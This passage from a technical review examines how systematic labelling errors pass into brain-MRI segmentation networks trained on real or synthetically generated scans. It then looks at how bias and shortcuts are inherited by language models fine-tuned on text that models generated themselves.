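The two sets of labels also agree with each other at about 88. After training on real scans, the two versions therefore differed about as much as their labels did, and each closely matched the labels it was trained on. We would expect this from a model that inherits systematic tendencies from its labels. After training on generated scans, the versions matched their own labels less closely but agreed with each other much more.

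The scores also limit how far the volumes can differ. If one outline has volume V and the other has volume rV, with r at least 1, the overlap cannot be larger than V. So

Dice ≤ 2V / (V + rV) = 2 / (1 + r), and therefore r ≤ 2/Dice − 1

For a Dice score of 0.94, r can be at most 1.13, so the two versions trained on generated scans can differ in volume by at most about 13%, roughly half of the 25% difference between the label sets. This limit is calculated from the published average scores, and Valabregue and colleagues do not give the models' volumes under the two definitions. Rounding alone could put the limit anywhere from 12% to 14%, and it could be higher for individual babies.

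The actual difference in average volume could also be zero, because two outlines of equal volume would score 0.94 if 6% of each lay outside the other. For the versions trained on real scans, a score of 0.88 allows a difference of up to 27%, so they could have inherited the full 25% difference.

Under this formula, two outlines whose volumes differ by 25% cannot score above 0.89. The two definitions' outlines scored about 0.88, so about 99% of the smaller grey matter must lie inside the larger one. Almost all of the disagreement is about how thick the cortex is, and it is in a consistent direction, which makes it a good stand-in for a systematic label error.

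### Reduced dependence on the labels

Training on generated scans clearly made the model less dependent on the label definition, but the experiment does not show that it became independent. The remaining disagreement could have several causes. Two training runs rarely produce identical networks, even with the same labels. A network trained only on thick or only on thin cortex may also default to that thickness where the edge of the cortex is blurred.

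One change to the generator may have carried some of the label definition into the generated scans, as could also have happened with SynthSeg's heart templates. For half of the generated scans, Valabregue and colleagues divided the white matter label into two to six regions according to the brightness of the real scan. Under the surface definition, one of these regions could be a rim of tissue that Draw-EM labels as cortex. Carrying over the definition in this way would make the two versions less alike, so it cannot explain their agreement.

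If the two versions drew nearly the same outline, that would explain the low score of 86, because one outline cannot closely match two sets of labels that differ by 25% in volume. The outline was apparently closer to the Draw-EM labels, since the Draw-EM version scored 92. Testing each version against the other's labels would have shown whether the outlines were nearly the same, but the study does not report those scores.

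A later model gives some support. Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026), in *SIAM*, trained a network on scans generated from six detailed templates, none of which came from a newborn or from Draw-EM. The network scored 91.2 against the Draw-EM grey matter in 20 of the oldest newborns from the same project. That is close to the 92 scored by the version trained on Draw-EM labels, although the two were tested on different sets of babies. The result does not show that Draw-EM's grey matter has the right thickness, because two segmentations can score 91.2 and still differ in volume by 19%.

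Agreement between the versions is not evidence of accuracy either, because both learned from the same generator and could share any error it introduces.

### What a lower score can mean

In the first of three experiments, Valabregue and colleagues used only the Draw-EM labels and averaged Dice over all tissues. The model trained on real scans scored 96, and the best model trained on generated scans scored slightly above 92.

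A more accurate outline can get a lower Dice score, because Dice measures overlap with the labels, including their errors. If the labels make the cortex 25% too large, a model that outlines the cortex correctly scores only 0.89. A model that puts part of the cortex in the wrong place can get the same score, so someone has to look at the scans to tell the two apart.

In *SIAM*, the model scored similarly low on two scans of children with brain abnormalities, but for different reasons. The reference labels for one scan contained large errors, while on the other the model failed where greatly enlarged ventricles distorted the cortex.

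Valabregue and colleagues found that low scores among the newborns had two causes. In the older babies, the best model trained on generated scans followed the visible edges more closely than the Draw-EM labels did, and it lost points mainly through small differences from those labels along the boundary. In the youngest babies, the model made real mistakes. The researchers judged the outlines themselves and do not describe hiding which source each outline came from, so their judgements are weaker evidence than a blinded comparison.

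### Failures on the youngest babies

The original SynthSeg method did much worse than the improved version. Its average Dice was 87, nine points lower than with training on real scans. The gap was 5 to 6 points for white matter and several deep structures, 10 for grey matter and 20 for fluid (Valabregue, Girka and colleagues, 2023 preprint).

Scores fell by another nine points in babies under 32 weeks. The network labelled large areas of white matter as grey matter, even in sharp images with clear contrast. This surprised the researchers, because the cortex has few folds at that age and should be easier to outline. They suspect the error arose because the generator draws each tissue's brightness values from a single bell curve, while the white matter of an immature brain varies a great deal. The labels don't explain the drop, since the model trained on real scans used the same ones and lost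 little accuracy in this group.

Simulated head movement helped most. When Valabregue and colleagues added it to half of the generated scans, average Dice rose from 87 to 92. The improvement may have little to do with movement itself, because simulated movement mixes the signals of neighbouring tissues and leaves bands in the white matter that resemble the layers in a developing brain. The researchers call the gain a possible "positive side effect". Dividing the white matter into regions also helped, though less, and using both changes was slightly better than using movement alone. Some errors remained in the youngest babies.

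These repairs complicate the comparison between real and synthetic training. The researchers tested only their best generator under both definitions, so nobody knows whether the original generator would have depended on the labels as much.

### The same babies in another type of scan

The second experiment changed the images instead of the labels. The researchers had trained the real-scan model on T2 scans, in which a newborn's tissues are easiest to tell apart, and tested it on T1 scans of the same babies. Its average Dice fell below 10. The model had learned how bright grey matter is in T2 scans, and marked whatever had that brightness in the T1 scans as grey matter.

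This failure suggests how the model could also learn a labelling habit. A voxel at the edge of the cortex often contains two tissues and has an intermediate brightness. If one definition usually counts such voxels as cortex and the other does not, a network trained on a single type of scan can learn each definition's brightness cutoff. It cannot learn a fixed cutoff from generated scans because their contrast is random. Valabregue and colleagues did not test this explanation.

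The model trained on generated scans worked on both T1 and T2 scans. Across the 704 sessions, its grey matter volumes from the two scan types had a correlation above 0.99, although the T1 volumes were about 5% larger. The high correlation means that the model ranks the babies almost identically from either scan, but correlation cannot detect a constant bias.

Its average Dice was nevertheless four points lower on T1 than on T2. The researchers attribute most of this loss to the labels, which Draw-EM had made from the T2 scans. Where the T1 and T2 images did not line up, the labels were offset from the anatomy in the T1 scan. The losses in the 2023 preprint fit this explanation. Dice fell by only 0.7 points in deep grey matter but by 5.4 in the cortex, where a small shift matters more.

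The researchers also examined 33 sessions with unusually low grey matter scores on T1. In 11, the T1 and T2 images were visibly misaligned. In 12, the T1 scan was poor. The other 10 were scans of very young babies, on whom the model really was less accurate. The researchers suggest comparing a model's T1 and T2 outlines to find misaligned scans.

### Label faults that real training corrected

The model trained on real scans did not reproduce every error in the labels. Valabregue and colleagues looked at the 35 sessions in which this model agreed least with Draw-EM. In 23, the scan was good but the Draw-EM labels had obvious and fairly large errors. In another 11, a lower-quality scan had caused errors in the Draw-EM labels, and the model's outline looked much more plausible. The model was clearly wrong in only one case, a baby with unusually large ventricles.

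So the model reproduced the consistent thickness of its labels but left out many of their isolated faults, even though it learned from only 15 sessions. The experiment with two definitions gave a similar result. Agreement between the two sets of labels varied widely from baby to baby, partly because the surfaces were badly placed in some spots, but agreement between the two versions trained on real scans varied less. Theory predicts both results, because a model can learn an error only to the extent that it can be predicted from the image.

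Ma and colleagues found the same mixture of improvement and inherited error in separate work on these scans. They trained a network on the project's automatic surfaces, using 60% of 879 scans. Four experts then compared the network's surfaces with the project's on 30 other scans, without knowing which were which. On average, they preferred the network's surfaces in 54.2% of comparisons, judged the two equal in 28.3%, and preferred the project's in 17.5%. Where the network failed, it produced damaged patches at the back of the brain, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the surfaces it was trained on.

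The patches at the top and back recur in the same places, and Ma and colleagues call them systematic, yet the network often did not reproduce them. Its design may have helped, because it can only deform a smooth starting surface and so cannot easily copy a jagged fault. The exact damage may also vary too much between babies for a network to predict. Valabregue and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learning from real data will reproduce "any systematic bias". Their experiment supports this only for a shift in thickness across the whole cortex.

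They add that models trained on generated scans can avoid the bias. In 2026, Valabregue and colleagues narrowed this claim to exclude systematic errors in the shapes of the templates.

### What a stronger test would need

The main result comes from one collection of scans from one scanner, with 15 training sessions and apparently one training run per condition. A model trained on more real scans might average out more faults, but probably not the difference in thickness, because every training label had it.

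The paper's results section gives 88 for the agreement between the two versions trained on real scans, but its discussion gives 0.85, both for these versions and for the labels. The preprint has the same mismatch. The main finding holds either way, because 94 is well above both 88 and 85. If 0.85 is right for the labels, about 96% of the smaller grey matter label lies inside the larger one, instead of 99%.

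Valabregue and colleagues acknowledge that without verified anatomy they can draw conclusions about consistency but not accuracy. They decided against manual outlines because human experts have their own biases, which are hard to control.

Repeating each condition with different random seeds would show how much of the disagreement at 94 is variation between runs. Five runs for each of the four conditions would take 120 days on one graphics processor of the kind the researchers used, or less on several. They should also report the models' volumes and score each version against both sets of labels.

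In the existing comparison, the generated scans differ from real ones in two ways, since they match their labels exactly and have random contrast. Another useful test would keep the exact match but give the generated scans the typical brightness of a real T2 scan. If the exact match explains the close agreement between the two versions, they should still agree closely under this condition. If they agree less, random contrast explains more of the result.

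Testing on a second collection would help, but its labels may follow yet another definition. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Generalization in Fetal Brain MRI Segmentation* (2024) mentions that Draw-EM and the labels of FeTA, a collection of fetal brain scans, define the ventricles slightly differently. Researchers would therefore need to label both collections under both definitions.

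Measuring accuracy requires scans with known anatomy, which can be simulated. *SIAM* includes a test on simulated scans of 20 people in which the cortex becomes thinner by known amounts, from 0.1 to 1 mm. A similar test on simulated newborn brains of known thickness could measure the accuracy of models trained under the two newborn definitions. However, a learned generator made the existing simulated scans from FreeSurfer's surfaces, so they could contain errors from both the generator and the surfaces. Measurements of cortical thickness in tissue would be a more independent reference.

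## Label errors that generated images still carry

The two label definitions in the newborn comparison gave the cortex different thicknesses, and scans usually show where the cortex ends. Other labelling errors assign part of one structure to another. In a well-documented case, FreeSurfer's outline of the putamen, a deep brain structure that helps control movement, regularly includes part of the claustrum, a thin sheet of grey matter next to it. The outline crosses the external capsule, the narrow layer of white matter between them.

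Perlaki, Horvath and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of accuracy between FSL's FIRST and Freesurfer*, studied this error in 30 healthy young adults. Two observers outlined the putamen by hand, and two versions of FreeSurfer outlined it automatically. FreeSurfer's median volumes were 3–13% larger than the observers'. The observers checked FreeSurfer's outlines slice by slice and found that the putamen outline included part of the claustrum in every participant and in the sample brain that comes with FreeSurfer. They did not find this error in the outlines from FIRST, a competing program.

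The surplus was similar from person to person. Perlaki and colleagues found that agreement between FreeSurfer and the observers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 when a constant difference in volume was ignored and from 0.47 to 0.67 when it was counted. The error is therefore tolerable when measuring how the putamen shrinks with age, but not when measuring its actual volume. The surplus may be larger in children. *Feasibility of Non-Sedate Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Children with Cerebral Palsy* (2026) reports FreeSurfer volumes 17.8–29.8% above manual ones, though only for three participants and one template brain, and movement blurred some of the scans.

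### Why a matching image does not help

For example, four neighbouring voxels running outwards from the putamen might contain, in order, putamen, external capsule, claustrum and white matter. In this scan, grey matter has a brightness of 100 and white matter 150. A FreeSurfer template labels the first three voxels putamen, so the generator gives all three a brightness of 100. The generated image matches its label exactly, but it shows a putamen that is too wide and no claustrum.

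The network then receives the real scan. The table shows how badly each of three possible labellings fits the scan, measured by the sum of squared differences in brightness. The capsule is often blurred in a scan with 1 mm voxels, and its brightness is then 125.

| Labels for the four voxels | Misfit, blurred capsule | Misfit, sharp capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Putamen, putamen, putamen, white matter | 625 | 2,500 |
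| Putamen, white matter, white matter, white matter | 3,125 | 2,500 |
| Putamen, white matter, claustrum, white matter | 625 | 0 |

The third labelling is correct, but a network without a claustrum class cannot produce it. Of the other two, the wide putamen matches the blurred scan better and the sharp scan equally well. It also scores higher on the formula's shape term, because it is common in the templates and the narrow putamen is rare or absent. The wide putamen is therefore the more probable labelling for both scans.

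SynthSeg does make this mistake. *A Contrast-Agnostic Method for Ultra-High Resolution Claustrum Segmentation* (Mauri, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which SynthSeg labelled parts of the claustrum as putamen on detailed scans of donated brains. This example alone is weak evidence, because SynthSeg works with 1 mm voxels and its developers did not design it for single hemispheres of donated brains. However, comparisons on ordinary scans also support the claim.

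### Six edited templates

To keep such errors out of their 2026 model, SIAM, Valabregue and colleagues built it from six closely checked templates instead of the thousand automatic ones used for SynthSeg. They compared it with four other networks on two collections of scans. In the 20 scans of MICCAI 2012, people outlined the putamen by hand. In the 101 scans of Mindboggle, the putamen labels came from FreeSurfer, although the collection is known as manually labelled. The table gives Dice scores for the putamen, multiplied by 100.

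| Model | Training images | Source of training labels | Manual reference | FreeSurfer reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAM | Generated | Six edited templates | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| FastSurfer | Real | FreeSurfer | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| GOUHFI | Generated | FastSurfer | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| SuperSynth | Generated | FreeSurfer | 86.0 | 89.0 |
| SynthSeg | Generated | FreeSurfer, plus 20 manual templates | 85.1 | 89.2 |

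The models' order reverses between the two references, apart from a tie in the middle. SIAM is 5.1 points ahead of SynthSeg on the manual reference and 2.4 points behind it on the FreeSurfer one. Part of the change could come from the scans, because the two collections contain different people. But Valabregue and colleagues also examined the outlines, and report that the FreeSurfer reference and every model except SIAM included part of the claustrum. An outline that contains the whole putamen plus 10% extra volume loses 5 points of Dice, so an error of the size that Perlaki and colleagues measured is large enough to reorder the models.

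SIAM's good score on the manual reference is less independent than it looks. Valabregue and colleagues call the templates manually annotated, but people outlined only one of the six by hand. For the other five, FreeSurfer drafted the labels for the cortex, white matter, hippocampus, amygdala and ventricles, and a network called AssemblyNet drafted those for the putamen and other deep structures. One expert with 20 years' experience then inspected and edited everything. The brain structures needed only minor corrections, so most of the several weeks spent on each head presumably went into the skull, vessels and other tissues that the programs did not label.

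AssemblyNet's developers trained it on an extended version of the MICCAI 2012 collection. SIAM's putamen outline therefore derives partly from the same manual protocol it is scored against, and some of its lead may come from sharing that protocol's conventions. Excluding the claustrum is still an improvement, because anatomists agree that it is a separate structure. Comparing SIAM's putamen with one outlined by a third group, under its own protocol, would show how much of the 90.2 reflects accuracy and how much reflects shared convention.

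A single editor can also add a bias. The two observers in the study by Perlaki and colleagues each had eight years of experience and agreed well about which people had large or small caudate nuclei, but one consistently drew the caudate slightly smaller than the other did. If SIAM's editor has a similar habit, it affects all the edited templates. A second expert could re-edit the templates without seeing the first expert's changes, and the developers could then train a model on each version and compare the volumes the models produce.

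SIAM's low scores are harder to interpret where its output differs from both references. SIAM scored lowest of the five models on the cerebellum and the thalamus in both collections. For the cerebellum, Valabregue and colleagues argue that SIAM follows fine folds that the references smooth over, and their example images support this. They do not offer a similar explanation for the thalamus. SIAM's outline of the thalamus may simply be worse, and checking this would require a better reference.

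### Two accounts of the putamen error

Members of the same research group have given opposite accounts of how synthetic training affects this error. The abstract of *Unraveling Systematic Biases in Brain Segmentation*, a 2024 conference paper by Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues, reports that synthetic training was effective in correcting the inclusion of the claustrum. In 2026, Valabregue and colleagues wrote that models trained on generated images learn the faulty shape from their templates and reproduce it.

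The 2026 paper cites the group's 2024 work for this, apparently the newborn study. But in that study Valabregue and colleagues used labels that combine the deep grey matter, including the putamen, into one class, so they could not have measured this error. The conference abstract does cover the putamen and mentions validation on "high-quality datasets", but it gives no scores and does not identify the templates.

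If those templates had a corrected putamen, the two statements are compatible, because a generator reproduces accurate shapes as well as faulty ones. But the abstract describes the biases as present in the training labels, which suggests that the templates were faulty. If so, the network must have at least partly recovered the true edge from the scans, and the two papers conflict.

The 2026 scores show little sign of such a recovery. GOUHFI trained only on images generated from FastSurfer's labels for 206 high-resolution scans, and FastSurfer had learned from FreeSurfer's labels on real scans. If generated images removed the putamen error, GOUHFI should score higher than FastSurfer against the manual reference and lower against the FreeSurfer one. The two models score within 0.2 points of each other on both. However, they also differ in resolution and training scans, so this is not a controlled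 test.

A controlled test would repeat the newborn comparison with two versions of the putamen labels, one with the strip of claustrum and one without. Researchers would count how many voxels of a hand-drawn claustrum each network labels as putamen. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it will remain unclear whether synthetic training reduces this error at all. It seems unlikely to eliminate the error, because three models trained on generated images still make it.

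### Measuring a known loss of tissue

A model that draws correct outlines in healthy people may still measure disease incorrectly. Valabregue and colleagues therefore tested the models on their simulated scans, in which the cortex thins by six known amounts. They report an error for the relative loss of grey matter, averaged here over all six amounts.

| Program | Training images | Error in measured tissue loss | Dice for grey matter before any loss |
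|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSurfer | Not a neural network | 23.6% | – |
| SIAM | Generated | 24.0% | 94.1 |
| FastSurfer | Real | 24.5% | 93.6 |
| GOUHFI | Generated | 30.6% | 94.2 |
| SuperSynth | Generated | 45.7% | 92.4 |
| SynthSeg | Generated | 68.3% | 85.2 |

These figures most likely give the share of the loss that each program missed. The formula printed in the paper cannot produce them, because it would give an error of only −4% for a model that detected none of a 4% tissue loss. If so, SynthSeg would measure a real loss of 5% as about 1.6%, and SIAM as 3.8%.

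Synthetic training alone does not make measurements accurate. Four models trained on generated images range from 24% to 68%, and the best only matches a network trained on real scans with FreeSurfer's labels. Dice scores would not have shown this, because SuperSynth scored within two points of SIAM but missed almost twice as much of the loss.

The test may favour programs whose labels came from FreeSurfer, because its simulated scans derive from FreeSurfer's surfaces. FreeSurfer supplied the labels for FastSurfer and the initial labels for most of SIAM's cortex. But SynthSeg's templates also came mostly from FreeSurfer, so this possible bias cannot explain SynthSeg's poor result.

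A more likely explanation is that SynthSeg's training images varied too little in thickness. In the earlier example of an edge in one dimension, a model that gives its templates a weight *w* captures only 1 − *w* of any change in the edge. SynthSeg deforms its templates smoothly, which mostly stretches the cortex along with the tissue around it. SIAM's generator also thickens or thins structures independently, in steps of 0.25 mm. It works at a finer resolution and assigns a mixed brightness to voxels that contain two tissues. Valabregue and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unclear which helped most.

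The result seems to contradict the finding by Billot and colleagues that SynthSeg separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by hippocampal volume as well as FreeSurfer does. Valabregue and colleagues point out that the hippocampus and the whole cortex are different tasks. Billot and colleagues also measured the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If a model reports only a third of each person's deviation from the average, the difference between the groups and the standard deviation both shrink to a third, so their ratio doesn't change.

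### Structures without a label

Errors can also return through the choice of classes. SynthSeg's classes include the putamen, white matter and cortex but no claustrum, so in its training images the claustrum always has the brightness of some other tissue. The dura mater, a membrane around the brain, causes a similar problem. It looks like grey matter on T1 scans, and Valabregue and colleagues found that FreeSurfer, FastSurfer and GOUHFI often included it in the cortex. SIAM, which has a class for the dura mater, made this error less often.

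Adding a class can create an error in the opposite direction. Mauri and colleagues drew the claustrum by hand in 18 hemispheres to train a version of SynthSeg. They used the original SynthSeg to label everything around the claustrum, pasted their own outlines on top, and relabeled every voxel touching the claustrum as white matter. This removed SynthSeg's putamen error wherever the claustrum outlines overlapped its putamen label, but any other mistakes in its labels stayed in the new templates.

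The new model's claustrum outlines were 13% larger than the manual ones in the same detailed scans. In ordinary scans of 581 people, the model's average volume was 43% above the manual average, although the manual outlines came from different people. Mauri and colleagues think the likely cause is that the claustrum, which is sometimes only 0.5 mm wide, shares voxels with other tissue. They also inspected the most suspicious outlines and found that the most common mistake was labeling part of the putamen as claustrum.

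SIAM doesn't label the claustrum as putamen, even though it has no claustrum class, probably because none of its templates shows a putamen that extends that far. A separate class is therefore not always necessary if the template shapes are right. To check for this kind of error, developers can list the structures visible in a few real scans, outline the ones missing from their templates, and count how many of the outlined voxels the model assigns to each class.

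### Shapes and diseases that the templates lack

Even flawless templates can leave out part of the population. The hemispheres that Mauri and colleagues used came from people with an average age of 62, so a network could learn the claustrum shape typical of that age. Random deformation widens the range of shapes, but it doesn't necessarily produce the changes caused by disease. Valabregue and colleagues found that every model partly failed on the cortex in four children with severely enlarged ventricles. Only SIAM and SuperSynth outlined these children's deep structures about as well as those of children with milder abnormalities.

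How often the generator uses each template also matters. Shang, Kaandorp and colleagues (2026), in *Towards contrast-and pathology-agnostic clinical fetal brain MRI segmentation using SynthSeg*, changed the sampling to make fuller use of the variety in their training set. Segmentation improved notably in fetuses with severe abnormalities but became slightly worse in those with fewer abnormalities. We would expect this trade-off if the network's predictions depend on how often each shape appears in training, because making unusual shapes more common would also make the network more likely to predict them where they are absent.

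An average score over mostly healthy people would hide such errors, so developers should report results separately for each disease and age group. They can also alter a template by a known amount, generate a scan from it, and measure how much of the change the network recovers. If it consistently recovers too little, it is biased towards the typical brain shape. Developers can use their own generator for this test because it measures how the templates influence the network, not how realistic the images are.

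### Tuning the generator on real labels

Generated images may also be too noisy, too clean or too simple. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learn2Synth*, let real scans correct this without training the segmentation network on them directly. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Generate an image from a template, pass it through an adjustable augmentation function, and update the segmentation network so that it recovers the template.
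2. Run the updated network on a real scan, compare its output with the real label, and update only the augmentation function, so that its next images will train the network better.

The second step works because the network's weights depend on the images the function produced, so Hu and colleagues can calculate how a small change in those images would have altered the error on the real scan.

They say this avoids biasing the network towards the properties of the real training set. That is plausible for brightness and noise. But the second step rewards agreement with the real labels, including their errors, and in one of their experiments those labels were generated automatically.

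How much of a label error can enter the generated images depends on what the function can change. One version is a neural network that can alter any part of the image. If the real labels always place edges two voxels to the right of where they appear, this version could move every visible edge in the generated images two voxels to the left of its label. The segmentation network would then learn to draw edges two voxels too far to the right, and its score against the real labels would improve.

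The other version can adjust only noise and gradual changes in brightness, so it can't move an edge. It could still make the network rely more on biased templates. In the earlier example, the true edges average 50 with a standard deviation of 3, and the labels and templates average 52. For sharp real scans, the most accurate model gives the templates no weight. Its squared error is 0 against the true edges and 4 against the labels. Extra noise in training would raise the weight to 0.31, which lowers the error against the labels to 2.8 but raises the error against the true edges to 1.2. Tuning on the labels would therefore lead to too much noise.

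Both effects follow from the design of the method, and Hu and colleagues did not set out to measure them. Developers could check for the first by seeing whether edges in the tuned images still line up with edges in the templates. They could detect either effect by tuning the generator twice with the same templates, each time on labels made under a different definition. Any consistent difference between the resulting outlines must have come through the tuning.

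### Fine-tuning on real scans

Fine-tuning a synthetically trained network on real scans more directly brings back the mismatch between image and label that synthetic training had removed. Developers usually fine-tune to recover the accuracy lost because generated images look different from real ones.

Mixing real scans with generated images from the start carries the same risk, even if only a small share of the images are real. A flexible network can tell the two apart, and all its realistic-looking examples have biased labels, so it can learn the full bias for real scans. Hu and colleagues warn that such a network may overfit some of its filters to the few real scans.

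*DRIFTS* (Zalevskyi, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) combines synthetic training with weight interpolation for fetal brain scans. Weight interpolation averages the weights of two networks, for instance the same network before and after fine-tuning. In that case, the averaged network might keep part of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and take on only part of the label error, but the two proportions may differ.

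Researchers can check whether fine-tuning taught the network a label error by saving the network beforehand and comparing the two versions on the same scans. If fine-tuning only corrects mistakes, the changes should vary in direction and occur mainly where the first version was visibly wrong. If the network's outline of the putamen expands on the side next to the claustrum in nearly everyone, the network has learned the error from the real labels.

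### Choosing a model by biased scores

Label errors can influence the final model even if the network never trains on them. Developers usually choose among versions of a network saved during training, keeping the one that scores best on some labelled real scans. Mauri and colleagues did this in their cross-validation. For the final model, they aligned all the brains to a standard one, compared 100 saved versions by how closely each one's outlines resembled at least one of the manual outlines, and kept the 19th version. If the manual outlines had been too wide, this procedure would have favoured versions that drew wide outlines.

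Selection has a weaker effect than training because it can only pick from existing versions. If none of them includes the claustrum, selection can't add it, whatever the reference. But selection can still have a large effect when the candidates vary. For example, a developer choosing between SIAM and SynthSeg by putamen score would pick SynthSeg using the FreeSurfer reference and SIAM using the manual one.

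Choosing a model by how well its outlines agree across repeated scans is no safer. When Valabregue and colleagues compared each model's putamen outlines on T1 and T2 scans of the same people, SIAM and SuperSynth both scored 96.1, though only SuperSynth included part of the claustrum. Developers can instead repeat the selection with references from a second protocol. If a different model scores best, they should look at where the outlines differ before trusting either score. Manual references need checking too, because the MICCAI 2012 labels that exclude the claustrum also appear to make the cortex too thick.

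## Training data produced by learned models

SynthSeg's generator follows rules that its developers wrote. Nobody can write such rules for a biography, a product review or a convincing photograph of a bird, so developers use learned models to generate synthetic examples of these.

A learned generator does not guarantee that an image matches its label. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the true edge is at position 50 and the annotator marks it at 52. Given the label 52, a rule-based generator changes the brightness at 52. A generator trained on that annotator's scans and labels has learned that edges appear two voxels to the left of their labels, so it changes the brightness at 50. A network trained on the learned generator's images will mark edges two voxels too far to the right, just as it would after training on the real scans.

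In general, an ideal learned generator reproduces the joint distribution of examples and labels in its training data, including the errors. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what its output can contain:

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D, P, C)

Here T is the truth, S is the synthetic data, D is everything the generator learned from, P is the prompt, and C is any outside check on the output, such as a program that tests the answers. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. Generating more data enlarges S but adds nothing to D, P or C.

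Suppose ten outlines of one hippocampus share a volume overestimate of 300 mm³ and also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 100 mm³. The mean of their volumes has an expected squared error of 300² + 100²/10 = 91,000. If a generator learns from these ten volumes and produces *m* new ones, the mean of the new volumes has an expected squared error of 91,000 + 100²/*m*. With ten new volumes the error is 92,000, and generating more cannot reduce it below 91,000.

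Synthetic data can still be useful within this limit, because a generator can average out random label errors that another network would have memorised, and because D usually contains far more than the labels a developer is worried about.

### Labelling, writing or both

Early work used language models to annotate text that people had written, but Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, note that researchers increasingly have them write whole training sets. Which errors can enter the data depends on what the model contributes, as in this example of a toxicity classifier:

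| What the model does | What comes from outside | A possible systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels real comments | The comments | It labels every heated comment toxic |
| Writes a comment for a chosen label | The label and the balance of classes | Its toxic comments all contain swear words, so polite abuse is missing |
| Writes comments and labels them | Only the prompt | Both of these |

When a model only labels real comments, a person can check its answers on a sample. If the model instead writes a comment for a label chosen in advance, the comment may not fit the label. Automatic checks catch only some of these faults. Lago and colleagues had language models write sentences together with their grammatical trees, then used a program to repair malformed trees. Structural repairs were much more common than corrections to the names of grammatical relations (about 28% against 2%). A repaired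 tree is valid but may still describe its sentence incorrectly.

### Bias inheritance in language models

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of fine-tuning a language model on text it wrote itself. It compares training on real data alone with training on sets in which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data is the model's own text. The paper calls the spread and amplification of biases through such data *bias inheritance*.

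Their prompts introduced bias in six ways. *Contextual* prompts described one person, while *contrastive* prompts made the model compare two, for example by asking for a biography of the more outstanding of two dentists. Each type had three versions. One named a single characteristic such as sex, one combined several such as age, sex and culture, and one gave only a person's name. For gender, the researchers added a neutral prompt that mentioned only the profession.

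They tested the fine-tuned models on ten tasks, three about gender and seven about culture. They trained the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,600 examples for the gender tasks and 2,833 for the cultural ones.

| Task | Effect of adding the model's own text |
|---|---|
| Identifying a profession from a biography | Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's |
| Recommending a salary | Salaries rose for both sexes, but usually more for men |
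| Choosing a job candidate | Candidates with Spanish names gained, men more than women, and those with Arabic names lost |
| Detecting hate speech, spam, offensive or vulgar language | Scores generally improved in all four cultures when 10–20% of the data was synthetic |
| Detecting bias and abuse | Scores fell, and fell further as the synthetic share grew |
| Writing stories | Negative adjectives became rarer for Spanish names, and more common for Arabic names at 20% and 50% |

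Li and colleagues' plots show that the synthetic text widened the gap between men and women for salaries but narrowed it for identifying professions, although they write that it widened the gap. In identifying professions, the synthetic text raised accuracy for men's biographies, which was roughly 80–82%, and lowered it for women's, which was roughly 84–87%.

The synthetic examples also replaced real ones, because the training set stayed the same size. Having fewer real examples could explain a general loss of accuracy, but not why results for men and women moved in opposite directions. Li and colleagues suspect that men dominate the pretraining data, but when given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect.

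In tests with other models, the direction of the bias depended on the generator. In a larger experiment, the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with text from GPT-4o-mini and fine-tuned that model on the mixture. It then recommended women more often and at higher salaries, and men less often and at lower ones. According to the plots, it had already preferred women about three times out of four, so the synthetic data strengthened an existing preference. A DeepSeek model also shifted towards women, while four Qwen models shifted towards men. The larger Qwen models were affected at least as much as the smaller ones. Developers therefore have to measure each generator's bias rather than assume that it will repeat society's usual stereotypes.

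The researchers tried three remedies:

- putting a warning before each synthetic text that it may contain bias,
- masking words that reveal a person's sex or culture,
- adding a term to the loss that draws the average internal representations of real and synthetic text together.

All three methods reduced the drop in accuracy on women's biographies, where the warning worked best overall. The extra loss term worked best for hiring and salaries, and masking helped mainly when only 5% of the data was synthetic. Because the loss term uses the real text as its standard, it would preserve any bias in that text.

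### A shortcut that became more common

A generator can also strengthen a misleading pattern unrelated to social groups. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tests this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first if all its words appear there. A model that relies on this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The lawyer was followed by the judge" and "The lawyer followed the judge". The HANS test set consists of such pairs.

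Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on MultiNLI and had it write 1.8 million new sentence pairs. Among pairs labelled as entailment, 3.9% of the synthetic ones had complete word overlap, compared with 1.6% of the real ones. They then took classifiers trained on between 0 and 391,722 real pairs and trained them further on either real or synthetic pairs.

They expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. This pattern was clear only for the classifier that started with 20,000 real pairs. The classifier that started with the most real data also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the size of the synthetic set. In most settings, adding real pairs raised accuracy on HANS more than adding synthetic ones, or lowered it less.

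The published counts suggest that the damage was limited because overlap also became about twice as common among pairs with the other two labels. Overlap therefore predicted the label "follows" only slightly better than before. In a set with equal numbers of each label, an overlapping pair has that label about 90% of the time in the real data and 91% in the synthetic data.

Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set of 73,080 synthetic pairs, in which every pair labelled as following had complete overlap and no other pair did. This set had 24,360 examples of the shortcut and no exceptions, whereas a random synthetic set of that size would have about 940 examples and 90 exceptions. After the classifier was trained on the biased set, its accuracy on the relevant HANS traps fell towards zero. The classifier could therefore learn the shortcut, but it did not consistently do so from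 the generator's ordinary output. The study covers only one shortcut and one fairly weak generator, however, and *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that models trained to imitate another model's outputs often relied on misleading correlations more than their teachers did.

### Bias over successive models

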